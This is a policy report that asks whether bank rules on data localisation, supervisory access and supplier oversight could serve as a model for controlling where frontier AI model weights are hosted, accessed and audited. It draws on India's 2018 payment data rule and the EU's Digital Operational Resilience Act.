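# Bank data rules as a model for controlling where AI model weights are hosted, accessed and audited

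## Model weights and the ways a state can control them

Financial regulators in many countries tell banks and payment firms where to keep certain records. They also give their own inspectors the right to read those records, and they hold banks responsible for the technology companies that store and process data for them. Governments now face similar questions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they are stored in a computer file. Anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model without asking the company that made it. A state that cares who has the model therefore has reason to care where the file is kept, who can access it and who can check on the company that keeps it. Bank regulators have long experience with such questions, but it is far from clear whether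 their methods would work for weights, partly because a weights file is an unusual thing to regulate.

### The file

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot performs a long series of arithmetic operations on whatever the user types. Its architecture fixes which operations happen and in what order, and its weights set how much each one counts. Before training, the output is close to meaningless. Training feeds the model very large amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule that the Trump administration rescinded within four months, explains that the weights are worth guarding because they contain most of what a thief would want. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can reverse-engineer them more easily than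 it can train new weights.

The size of the file follows from simple multiplication: the number of weights (also known as parameters) times the storage that each one takes up. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 2.8 × 10¹² bytes = 2.8 terabytes

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced a model of that size in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a 4-bit storage format, which uses about half a byte per parameter and would reduce the file to roughly 1.4 terabytes. Other developers use more storage per parameter. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly released models, has 375 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and takes up 2.2 gigabytes, less than many film files.

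Even a very large model fits on a single hard drive that anyone can buy. Sending 2.8 terabytes takes a little over six hours at one gigabit per second and about 37 minutes at ten. The Bureau of Industry and Security overstated the speed when it warned that stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", but it did not overstate how serious the problem is.

An owner cannot reliably get back every copy of stolen model weights. Undoing the theft would mean finding and deleting every duplicate, including the ones nobody knows about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download and cannot roll back wholesale once released. Stolen weights may reach fewer people, and the thief may keep them secret, but the owner has no more control over the copies. A company that runs a model on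 its own servers can correct a fault for all users at once, but it cannot fix a copy on someone else's machine. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove built-in safeguards, such as refusals, with a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning), as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that model weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and that states would do better to govern the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recall in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but it spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. The comparison fits published weights much better than secret ones, because a competent mathematician could rediscover encryption methods. The weights of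 a closed frontier model exist in only a few places, and a rival without them has to pay for its own training run.

Hardware also matters because having the weights is not enough to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a model like Kimi K3 runs independently of its developer only for someone with enough computing power. Even at 1.4 terabytes, its weights are far too large for the memory of an ordinary home computer. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal with a large cloud budget could get the hardware, but a teenager with a stolen hard drive could not.

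### Hosting, access and audit

A rule can govern the hosting, access and audit of such a file. Hosting concerns where a copy of the weights is stored, including the country, the data centre and the company whose machines hold it. Access concerns who can reach the model, and it covers two situations that people often confuse. Some people hold a copy of the weights or can make one, while others can only send the model text over a network and receive answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Audit concerns who, other than the host, may inspect the host by reading its logs, entering its buildings or questioning its staff.

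A rule that only requires developers to keep model weights in domestic data centres leaves access and audit unregulated. Customers abroad can still use the model through an API, an engineer who logs in from abroad with the right credentials may still be able to copy the weights, and inspectors gain no right to find out whether this has happened. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) makes the same point about ordinary data, noting that a duty to store it locally does not stop foreign companies from accessing or managing it. The United States deliberately accepted this limit in its 2025 rule, which restricted the physical location of weights and large chip clusters but put no new limits on API use, so that foreign customers would keep the benefits. The rule also did not cover open weights, which was sensible because a location requirement can hardly bind a file that anyone may download.

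Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google already offer stronger control than storage alone, by letting a customer confine a model's processing and audit logs to a chosen region. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this "jurisdiction-bounded inference" (inference is the running of a trained model) and classes it as ready to use now. The paper also draws on research that distinguishes between the territory where the computing happens, the nationality of the company that provides it and the nationality of the firm that made the chips. For example, a data centre in Frankfurt that an American company runs on American chips is German only in the first sense.

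A state could also regulate only access to a model. The United States came close to this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The order applied even though no file crossed a border. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls (requirements to get a government licence before an item reaches a foreign place or person) on a running model, rather than on shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

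The order's wording left lawyers unsure how much it covered, and their doubts show how much access to a model's weights can differ from use of the model. Commentators on the legal site Lawfare observed that when a company serves a model over an API, the weights never leave its servers. A control on weights alone would therefore miss ordinary users but cover Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom the company might need to fix the fault that worried the government. A rule about who may use the model or access its weights also does not determine which country's police can enter the building where the weights are stored.

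A right of audit alone can reveal violations but does little to prevent them. If an inspector discovers that someone has already moved a copy of the weights in breach of the rules, the regulator can impose a fine, but this does not bring the copy back. Audit is useful because it lets the regulator check that a company is following hosting and access rules instead of relying on the company's word.

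### What financial regulators use, and why

The banking counterpart of a hosting rule is localisation, a legal duty to store or process data inside a country. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, finds no single accepted definition, though everyone agrees that localisation leads to more local storage or processing than there would otherwise be. The most important distinction for the comparison with weights is between exclusive rules, which forbid keeping any copy abroad, and mirror rules, which require a copy at home but let the firm keep others anywhere.

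Real laws range from mirror rules to exclusive rules. Sweden's Accounting Act is a plain mirror rule, requiring companies to keep their accounting information in Sweden for seven years without banning copies elsewhere. Australia requires electronic health records to be stored at home but lets patients and registered doctors access them from overseas. Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 expects firms to manage, process and store data inside the country, except where the storage technology is not available there. The OECD notes that a general duty to both store and process data locally amounts to a ban on transfer, so a rule can be exclusive without explicitly banning transfers. Most such measures apply to finance and payments, the public sector, and telecoms or cloud computing. India's central bank has applied one of the best known to payment data.

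Supervisory access is a regulator's right to see a firm's records or systems, wherever the firm holds them. In banking, the right is broad and does not depend on suspicion of wrongdoing. Wills writes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that bank supervisors may review internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, evaluate new products before they go on sale and require changes when a pattern worries them. According to the online proposal *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, supervisors in finance and nuclear power can demand virtually any company document.

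Outsourcing supervision rules keep a bank answerable for work done by its suppliers and let regulators examine those suppliers. A bank that rents its servers, for example, is still responsible to its regulator for an outage caused by the server provider. If a supplier is important enough, the regulator can question it directly.

Regulators wanted these tools partly to get records quickly when a bank is failing. The authority that takes charge needs to know within hours what the bank owes and to whom, and if the ledger is on a foreign server, a foreign court, a foreign insolvency official or a parent company with other priorities may block access. The OECD explains that governments often adopt mirror rules, which require a local copy of the data, so that their regulators do not run into the limits of their jurisdiction. Regulators also wanted salaries and card payments to go through even if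 a contractor abroad failed or fell out with its client. And as banks moved their computing to outside firms, supervisors risked having full powers only over companies that no longer held the records or ran the machines. Rules on suppliers let them supervise the firms that did.

### Records to read, weights to guard

Banks keep records locally so that a supervisor can read them, whereas a state would control weights to stop other people from copying them. This difference in purpose causes most of the difficulty in applying bank rules to AI, and it affects each tool differently.

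The risk of theft weakens the case for the mirror rule, which requires a local copy, more than for any other localisation rule. A second copy of a ledger survives if a fire or a hostile court takes the first, but a second copy of model weights gives thieves another place to steal them. If twenty governments each required a local copy of the same frontier model, the developer would have at least twenty-one sites to defend instead of one, and a thief could choose the weakest. Mirroring is the mildest form of localisation in finance, and the one economists and trading partners object to least, but it is the most dangerous form for weights. An exclusive rule at least does not multiply copies, though it may not make theft any harder.

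Bank secrecy complicates the contrast a little, because supervisors also care about leaks of account data, which harm customers. But nobody can operate a bank from a stolen copy of its ledger, whereas someone with a stolen copy of the weights and the chips to run it has the whole product.

Supervisory access is also less useful for model weights, because an official can learn little by reading the file. A loan book can show whether a bank is solvent, but a file of 2.8 trillion numbers shows almost nothing about what the model will do. In *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, Juneja and Sane (2026) contrast AI models, which are rented and keep changing, with the credit scorecards that banks used to build. Those were short lists of factors with fixed weightings that a supervisor could trace to documents and argue about. Inspectors of an AI developer would instead need to run tests on the model,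 read logs of who accessed the file and check the security around it. Each inspector with that access would also be another person whom a spy might target, a risk that Wills acknowledges in his own proposal.

The concern for continuity of service carries over from banking much better, and it is the strongest point in favour of the analogy. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work stopped in the middle of tasks, with no fault on the supplier's side that a contract could have covered. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might turn off overnight. Any bank supervisor would recognise that worry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the position of countries that host no frontier developer: they cannot regulate a model when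 it is created, but they have some say over its use. For such a country, a local copy of the weights, with chips to run it, would be a remedy. The developer's home country would see that copy as the hazard. Bank regulators have milder disputes of this kind, but a home regulator seldom fears that a foreign regulator will take the bank itself.

### Who has proposed borrowing from banking

Several people have proposed finance-style regulation for AI, but nearly all of them mean supervision and standards, and none of the fuller proposals covers where weights are kept. Wills, writing for the research organisation GovAI, would bar companies from training models above a computing-power threshold unless they submit to supervisors with bank-style rights to information. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, draws on the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis (the Basel III standards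 for banks and the American Dodd-Frank Act). Mehta argues that frontier AI now has the same weakness that banking regulation had before those reforms, which is that finding a risk does not mean that anyone acts on it.

The version with the most political backing is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of a government agency. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, dates his own proposal to April 2026. Google published a similar plan in June, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for such a body in a personal essay in July. Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reported to have helped develop a plan for one that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas gives the most detailed design, with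 safety tests before a model's release, examiners who audit developers, and appeals that end in federal court. His design would also bar cloud companies from offering a closed foreign model in the United States until the body had certified it. This rule would govern access, and a firm could comply with it while hosting the weights in any country.

The White House circulated a draft executive order to create this body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but rejects them as a substitute for public oversight.

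Applying localisation to weights, as central banks apply it to payment records, is an analogy with no prominent sponsor or established programme behind it. The closest thing to a location rule for weights, the American framework of January 2025, came from export control and did not draw on banking rules. Bank regulators that have dealt directly with frontier AI have done so through the banks they supervise. In May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that American regulators were considering how to supervise banks' dealings with Mythos, one of the two Anthropic models in the June order, along with wider guidance on the risks banks take on from outside suppliers (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*).

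## India's payment data rule

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank and payments regulator, sent banks and payment companies a letter titled *Storage of Payment System Data*. The letter gave them six months to move their records of Indian payments onto systems "only in India". This was an exclusive localisation rule, meaning that companies could not keep a second copy abroad. The Reserve Bank later enforced it against three global card companies.

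The Reserve Bank said it wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to payment data, including data held by operators' contractors and outside vendors, and had observed that some operators stored their data outside India. The records had to cover each transaction from end to end. If part of a transaction took place in another country, the operator could also store the data on that part there.

Operators had to report compliance by 15 October 2018 and then prove it with a System Audit Report. An auditor from a list kept by CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, had to certify that the move was complete. The operator's board had to approve the report, which was due at the Reserve Bank by 31 December 2018. The rule's legal basis was the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007, under which the Reserve Bank authorises payment operators.

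The rule required payment data to be stored only in India, which was more than the Reserve Bank needed for access to the records. A mirror rule, which requires a copy in India but allows copies abroad, would have given it that access. Much of the dispute that followed was about the ban on storing copies abroad.

### The argument over a second copy

American Express, Mastercard and Visa lobbied together against the rule within weeks. They expected to spend millions of dollars on local data centres and worried that other governments would copy India, according to The Wire's *India resists lobbying by US payment firms*. At a meeting in May, the Reserve Bank told them to comply instead of complaining. The US-India Business Council, a lobby group whose members include all three companies, sent a letter asking for a "reversal or an indefinite stay". It pointed out that Russia and Indonesia also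 required local storage but let companies send the data abroad as well.

India's finance ministry was more sympathetic. Shah and Kalra's *India proposes easing local data storage rules for foreign payment firms* describes the minutes of a June meeting at which the ministry suggested that companies could store data offshore if they kept a copy in India. NDTV's *India Says Storing Copies of Foreign Payment Firms' Data a Likely Solution* reported that Subhash Chandra Garg, the senior official who chaired the meeting, later confirmed that mirror copies were an option but left the decision to the Reserve Bank. Paytm, an Indian payment company, argued against its foreign rivals at the same meeting. NDTV noted that a strict rule gave Paytm an advantage because it already kept all its data in India.

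In October John Cornyn and Mark Warner, the co-chairs of the US Senate's India caucus, wrote to Prime Minister Narendra Modi that data localisation measures were "key trade barriers" (The Wire's *US senators urge India to moderate stance on data localisation*). PayPal, Amazon and the US government were among those who lobbied against the rule, according to Finextra's *India lifts ban on Mastercard issuing new cards*. The Reserve Bank did not accept a mirror copy of the data as compliance. When the rule took effect on 16 October, the bank's officials would not comment on what they might do to companies that missed the deadline, according to The Quint's *Visa, MasterCard, Amex Breach RBI's Data Localisation Deadline*. Most operators had complied by then, but 16 non-bank operators were still out of compliance that month, according to a law firm's timeline, Majmudar's *The Ban on Mastercard*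 (2021).

### What operators could still do abroad

The Reserve Bank answered the industry's practical questions on 26 June 2019, a date that India's Ministry of Finance, in *Failure of Credit Card Companies to Comply RBI's Directive* (2021), later gave to parliament. The Reserve Bank of India's guidance, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*, kept the ban on foreign storage but allowed foreign processing, on these terms:

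- An operator may process a payment outside India. It must then delete the data from its foreign systems and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever is earlier.
- It may also carry out later steps abroad, such as settlement (the transfer of money between the banks), if it does so in close to real time and stores the data only in India.
- It may not keep data abroad for the weeks or months in which a customer can dispute a charge. Staff who handle a dispute may fetch the record from India whenever they need it.
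- For a payment that crosses the border, it may keep a copy of the domestic part abroad as well.
- It may share data with a foreign regulator only with the Reserve Bank's approval.
- Foreign banks that already had permission to keep banking data abroad may continue, except for domestic payments.

The rule covered data including names, phone numbers, identity and tax numbers, account details, passwords and PINs, and the time and amount of each transaction. The audit had to examine how the operator stored and secured the data, maintained the database and restored it from backups. Operators were also responsible for their vendors.

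The rule is strict about hosting and audit but fairly relaxed about access, since a Mastercard employee in New York can open a record in India to settle a dispute. The clause on foreign regulators suggests that the word "only" helped the Reserve Bank by leaving foreign authorities no copy on their own territory to seize. In BloombergQuint's *International Card Companies To Be Fully Compliant With RBI Rules By September*, Vivek Belgavi of the consultancy PwC India named sovereignty, meaning control over who gets the data, as one of two principles behind the rule.

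### Three companies barred from new business

Storing data in India was quicker for Mastercard than deleting it abroad. The company stored new Indian transactions at its technology centre in Pune from 6 October 2018 but continued to keep data abroad. That December, Porush Singh, who ran its South Asian business, said that Mastercard operated in over 200 countries and that no other had asked it to delete data from its global servers. He said deletion was slow because customers can dispute old transactions and several parties take part in resolving each dispute (BloombergQuint's *Mastercard says will start deleting data of Indian cardholders from global servers*). Visa and Mastercard sent the Reserve Bank timetables, and the industry hoped to finish by September 2019. Inc42's *Mastercard Begins To Delete Indian Users Data From Global Servers* reported that Mastercard expected to finish deleting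 by the end of the year.

The rule affected newcomers before it affected the established card networks. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's instant payment network, withheld permission for a full launch from foreign companies that had not yet complied, including WhatsApp.

The Reserve Bank did not punish an established network until 30 months after the deadline. Bhatia, in *India's Ban on 'System Providers'*, attributes the delay mainly to continuing negotiations. Several banks had also claimed that the rule did not cover them because they held their licences under a different law. On 23 April 2021 the Reserve Bank barred American Express and Diners Club from adding domestic customers from 1 May (*RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks*). On 14 July it imposed the same bar on Mastercard, effective 22 July, noting the "lapse of considerable time and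 adequate opportunities being given" (Reserve Bank of India, 2021). All three networks' existing cards kept working.

Mastercard submitted an additional audit report before the Reserve Bank's bar on it began, but the Reserve Bank imposed the bar anyway. In emails obtained by Kalra (2021), Brendan Lynch, a senior US trade official, called the Indian measures "pretty draconian" and described Mastercard's "full court press" in Washington. The US government made no public comment.

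| Company | Bar on new customers | Length of the bar | Time from the October 2018 deadline to the lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners Club | 1 May 2021 to November 2021 | about 6 months | about 3 years 1 month |
| Mastercard | 22 July 2021 to 16 June 2022 | 329 days (almost 11 months) | 3 years 8 months |
| American Express | 1 May 2021 to 24 August 2022 | 480 days (almost 16 months) | 3 years 10 months |

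The last column shows how long each company took to satisfy the regulator, which is longer than it took to store data in India. Mastercard, for instance, had a local copy from the start. The Reserve Bank cited "satisfactory compliance" when it readmitted both Mastercard (Reserve Bank of India, 2022) and American Express (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). It did not specify in its public orders what each company had done wrong, so an outsider cannot tell whether the problem was leftover foreign copies, late deletion or a poor audit. The month for Diners Club comes from BQ Prime's *RBI lifts restrictions on Mastercard in India*.

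Visa, like its competitors, disliked the rule. It complained that India, like China, Indonesia, Russia, Thailand and Vietnam, favoured domestic payment companies, but it agreed to comply (BloombergQuint). Banking sources confirmed in July 2021 that Visa had complied, according to ThePrint's *What is data localisation*. At that time, Visa and RuPay, the Indian card network, were the only major networks that could still take new customers.

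The bar on Mastercard taking new customers in India greatly affected some banks. One estimate put Visa's share of cards in India at 45%, Mastercard's at 33% and RuPay's at 20% (BloombergQuint's *RBI Bars Mastercard From Taking On New Customers In India* (2021)). Telangana Today's *Mastercard ban to impact five private banks* (2021) reported that RBL Bank, Yes Bank and the lender Bajaj Finserv relied wholly on Mastercard to issue cards. IndusInd, ICICI and Axis relied on it for 35 to 40%, and Kotak Mahindra did not use it at all. RBL signed with Visa on the day of the order and expected the technical work to take eight to ten weeks. On that schedule, it could issue no new credit cards for seven to nine weeks after the bar began, although it had broken no rule itself.

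### Why the companies gave way

The Reserve Bank had authorised these companies to operate and could restrict that authorisation. It gave eight days' notice each time it did so. It had less direct power over online merchants and other firms without a licence, so banks and payment operators passed the duty on to them through contracts, as Bhatia describes.

The companies also had strong reasons to stay. Indians held about 900 million debit and credit cards in March 2018 and spent $52 billion with them that month, nearly double the November 2016 total. Mastercard said in 2019 that it was "bullish on India". Losing new customers there for a year probably cost more than building the storage.

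India could manage without any one card network because most large banks worked with more than one, shops accepted all the main cards, and Visa had room to grow. The bar on Mastercard would have been much harder to sustain if Visa had also failed to comply. American Express and Diners Club were small enough that few people noticed their absence.

The Reserve Bank also had few companies to watch, and each submitted an audit report that the bank could reject. An auditor cannot fully prove that no copy of the data survives on a forgotten backup tape abroad. This matters little for payments, because the Reserve Bank can still read the copy in India.

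### The objection about fraud

Card networks spot stolen cards partly by comparing purchases across countries. The companies argued that a ban on keeping Indian data abroad would hide part of the pattern and make India more vulnerable to crime. Singh warned of "weakening of the safety, security over a period of time", but gave no estimate of the effect. The US-India Business Council added that a natural disaster could cut off data held in one place. A government source replied that India "is not a small island nation" and did not need an overseas backup.

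The regulator saw fraud as a reason for the rule. Investigators who trace fraud or money laundering want quick access to the records, and India had recorded 57,411 cases of card fraud worth $43 million in the three years to December 2017.

The 2019 guidance considerably weakened the companies' objection. A network that processes a payment abroad can check it against global patterns as it happens, and it may keep copies of cross-border payments, where international fraud is most likely to show up. It loses the long history of domestic purchases from its global database, but some of that loss may be avoidable because the guidance does not mention statistical models trained on the data. A network could perhaps train a fraud model in India and use it elsewhere while every record stayed in the country.

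Nikhil Pahwa, a digital rights activist, told The Quint in 2018 that localisation was essentially a means of government surveillance in India, which had no data protection law at the time. Unlike the card companies, cardholders were not represented at the June meeting.

### Payment data and AI hosting in India since 2025

The Reserve Bank has continued to tighten its payment rules, recently with a focus on security. On 5 November 2026 it issued a single cybersecurity rulebook for non-bank payment operators, which covers annual system audits, safeguards for source code and stricter oversight of the outside companies that connect cash machines to banks (Business Standard, *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators*, 2026). *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) links the rulebook to weaknesses that AI creates.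 Three weeks later the Reserve Bank consolidated its card rules. The main change requires companies to get a customer's explicit consent before replacing the number of a renewed card with a stand-in code (Business Standard, *RBI consolidates card payment rules, reinforces safeguards on tokenisation*, 2026). None of the headline changes in either set of rules concerned where data is stored.

AI models reached Indian data centres without such an order. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models now run in Mumbai and Hyderabad through Amazon Bedrock, which rents out access to models, and Amazon keeps requests from its India endpoint inside the country. India has no blanket rule that personal data must stay there, but banks, hospitals and government bodies often prefer to keep data there (Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026)). For the models to run in India, copies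 of some of the most valuable American weights must be in memory on servers there. Amazon controls those servers, and the arrangement gives Indian officials no right to inspect them.

The government has put more effort into building alternatives. After the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, the Indian government began work on AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. By November officials were considering whether to tell critical government departments to avoid foreign frontier models. Twelve startups are developing 20 models with government approval, and one official said that some had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not explain the measure (Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026)). Rhodium Group's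 *Hyperscaler Heaven* describes a data centre boom, with a 20-year tax holiday, in which much of the domestic capacity stands idle, so computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect.

India has more experience than any other large democracy in making foreign companies delete data they hold abroad. For AI, it has so far chosen subsidies and procurement, which don't dictate where a foreign developer keeps its weights.

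### Applying the rule to weights

Some of the conditions that helped the Reserve Bank would hold for AI. There are few frontier developers, fewer than there were payment operators in 2018. They also want the Indian market, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed by serving it locally. And if the government barred one developer from taking new customers, the others could take the business, much as Visa did.

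An AI developer needs no authorisation from an Indian regulator to sell its model in India, so a regulator has no licence to restrict. A government could create a licence or act through companies that already hold one. For example, the Reserve Bank could tell banks to buy only from developers that keep their weights in certain places, and the banks would include this requirement in their contracts. This would reach only developers that want banks as customers, and it would not cover open weights, which a bank can download without a contract.

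India's sanction, a bar on new customers, would carry over well to rules on model weights. It costs the company money every month but lets existing users continue as before, whereas the June 2026 order cut users off from two models in the middle of their work. The bar would work only on a company that wants new customers in that market.

An audit of where model weights are stored would give much weaker assurance than an audit of payment data. A payment company that forgets a foreign backup breaks the rule without defeating its purpose, but if a developer forgets a foreign copy of its weights, a thief may take that copy. An auditor would have to show that no copy exists outside the permitted places, which is close to impossible for a file that fits on one hard drive. A single certificate on completion, as in 2018, would also go out of date quickly, because a developer can set up new servers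 within days. The annual audits in the 2026 rulebook are a better model, though a year is still a long time between checks.

The duty to delete foreign copies is the hardest part of the rule to apply to model weights. Payment records can mostly be separated by country, so Mastercard can delete the record of a purchase in Delhi from its servers in the United States without affecting a customer in Chicago. The exceptions are cross-border payments, for which the Reserve Bank allowed a second copy abroad. Model weights can't be separated this way, because the same weights are used to answer users in Delhi and Chicago. Every copy therefore resembles the record of a cross-border payment, and a similar exception for weights would exempt every foreign copy from deletion.

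A state that required a model's weights to be stored only on its territory would prevent every other country from hosting the model. If the United States imposed this rule on Claude, Anthropic would have to delete the weights from servers in Mumbai and Hyderabad and serve Indian users from the United States. Answers would arrive slightly later, though few people would notice in a chat window. The larger problems would be the need for more chips and electricity in one country and the loss of customers who want their data processed at home. If India imposed the same rule, no single model could comply with both. The developer would have to leave one market or train a separate model for it.

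The 24-hour allowance for foreign processing does not suit model weights either. A popular model runs around the clock, so the developer would have to delete and reload the weights every day, with no gain in security. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a 2.8-terabyte model almost four times within the allowance. The time limit makes sense for payment data because the Reserve Bank wanted to prevent a permanent archive abroad, but a thief could copy weights during a single brief stay.

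A narrower duty to delete could still be useful. It could require a developer to delete weights from foreign data centres when it retires a model, ends a contract with a cloud company or finishes a test, and an auditor could check each deletion against a list of the sites that had received a copy. This would reduce the number of places where a forgotten copy might remain, though it would not confine a model to one country. Mastercard had to do something similar with its old records, and that took far longer than setting up the storage in Pune.

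## Europe's oversight of banks' technology suppliers

The European Union supervises the companies that store and process banks' data under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and does not tell them which country to do it in. India's central bank could punish Mastercard because Mastercard needed its authorisation to run payments. Cloud companies and AI developers need no such licence. EU lawmakers therefore placed duties on financial firms, which do hold licences, and added direct oversight of the few suppliers on which many of those firms depend.

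In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the legal text of DORA, European Union lawmakers called it "inconceivable" to provide financial services without cloud computing, software and data services. They feared that an outage or cyberattack at a supplier could interrupt services across the financial system and erode trust in it. Their main concern was continuity of service, which affects how much of the law would suit model weights.

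### The register and the contract

DORA leaves each financial firm fully responsible for work it hands to a supplier. The firm must keep a register of all its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services and mark those that support a critical or important function. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its ability to meet the terms of its licence, as the failure of a bank's payment system would. The firm must report new contracts to its regulator at least once a year, hand over the register on request, and tell the regulator when it plans a new contract for a critical or important function.

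Before signing such a contract, the firm must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether it already relies on the same supplier for other important work. The contract itself must cover certain points, including these:

- It names the regions or countries where the supplier will provide the service and store and process the data. The supplier must warn the firm before changing them.
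- It lets the firm get its data back in a usable format if the supplier goes bankrupt or the contract ends.
- For critical functions, it gives the firm, its auditors and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier and to copy important documents on site. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.
- For critical functions, it obliges the supplier to keep working through a transition period while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house.

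The location clause only requires disclosure. A bank may agree to storage in Frankfurt, Virginia or both, as long as the contract says so, whereas India's rule fixed the location itself. The exit clause goes further, requiring the firm to have a plan for leaving the supplier, test it and review it periodically.

A small bank that rents servers from Amazon probably gains less from an "unrestricted" right of audit than the term suggests, because it has few people who could inspect a data centre and Amazon would lose little revenue if it left. Regulators who inspected the same supplier separately would also duplicate each other's work, and each would have only a partial view. The lawmakers gave these problems with separate inspections as a reason for a single inspection at EU level.

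### How regulators choose the critical suppliers

Three EU agencies run the direct oversight: the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and a third agency that covers insurers and pension funds. They take data from the firms' registers and decide which suppliers are critical third-party providers, the technology suppliers that come under direct oversight because many financial firms depend on them. They must consider:

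- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the assets those firms hold
- how many of the most important banks and other institutions rely on it
- whether firms rely on it for critical functions, either directly or through another company's subcontract
- how hard it would be to replace, given its market share, the complexity of its technology and the cost of moving data elsewhere.

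The agencies tell the supplier the result, and it has six weeks to respond. Once they formally designate it, oversight must begin within a month. Some suppliers are exempt, including those that serve only their own corporate group and those that work in a single member state for firms active only there. A supplier left off the list can apply to join it. According to the EBA's *DORA oversight*, the application costs a fixed €50,000, and the agencies answer within six months.

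One of the three agencies serves as Lead Overseer for each critical supplier. It is the agency whose sector accounts for the most assets among the supplier's customers, so a supplier used mainly by banks would normally have the EBA as its Lead Overseer. Each supplier also has a Joint Examination Team, with staff from the agencies and from the national regulators that supervise its customers.

### Inspections, recommendations and penalties

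The Lead Overseer writes a yearly plan for each supplier and then examines how well the supplier manages the risks it poses to financial firms. The examination covers areas such as data centre security, incident handling, testing, and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. The overseer can demand contracts, security audit reports and incident reports. Its staff can summon the supplier's representatives, enter its premises, and seal rooms or records during an inspection. The staff normally give notice of an inspection but can skip it in an emergency or if a warning would defeat the purpose.

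The overseer issues non-binding recommendations within three months of finishing an inspection. It may recommend encryption, faster software patches or different contract terms, or advise against hiring a particular subcontractor outside the EU if the risk is clear and serious. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it will not. If it does not answer or gives an inadequate explanation, the overseer names it publicly, with limited exceptions.

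The rest of the pressure on suppliers comes through the financial firms that use them. National regulators tell these firms about the risks that the overseer found, and each firm must take those risks into account. If a regulator thinks a firm has not done enough, it can warn the firm that a decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, it can order the firm to suspend its use of the service or end the contract. If every deadline runs to its maximum, this could take about seven months from the end of the inspection, and regulators must also allow firms enough time to move. That may be fast enough for fixing a bank's weak backup plan, but it is slow for a security hole that a thief could use the same day.

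Fines apply only when a supplier obstructs the overseer, for example by withholding documents, refusing an inspection or failing to report on its remedies. They do not apply when it rejects a recommendation. The overseer must wait at least 30 days after notifying the supplier of what it requires. It can then charge up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the most it could pay is:

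€100 billion ÷ 365 = €274 million a day

1% of €274 million = €2.74 million a day

€2.74 million × 182 days ≈ €500 million

That is about 0.5% of a year's turnover. A large company could afford to pay this to keep inspectors out, although its bank customers might then have to leave. Inspectors must warn a supplier of this risk if it opposes an inspection.

### Suppliers outside the EU

A financial firm may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. The EU wanted a company on its territory that it could collect penalties from. The subsidiary does not have to hold any data, and suppliers may serve European banks from anywhere in the world. The preamble states that DORA "does not impose a data localisation obligation".

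Because the data can be anywhere, inspectors may need to travel. They must first try to get what they need from the subsidiary and from sites in the EU. If that fails, they can inspect a site abroad that the supplier uses to serve EU financial firms. The supplier has to consent, and the country's own authority must have received notice and raised no objection. Even then, the inspectors have fewer powers than at home:

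| What inspectors may do | In the EU | Outside the EU, with consent and no official objection |
|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises | Yes | Yes |
| Examine and copy records | Yes | Yes |
| Interview people who agree to it | Yes | Yes |
| Summon the supplier's representatives | Yes | No |
| Request records of phone and data traffic | Yes | No |
| Seal premises or records | Yes | No |

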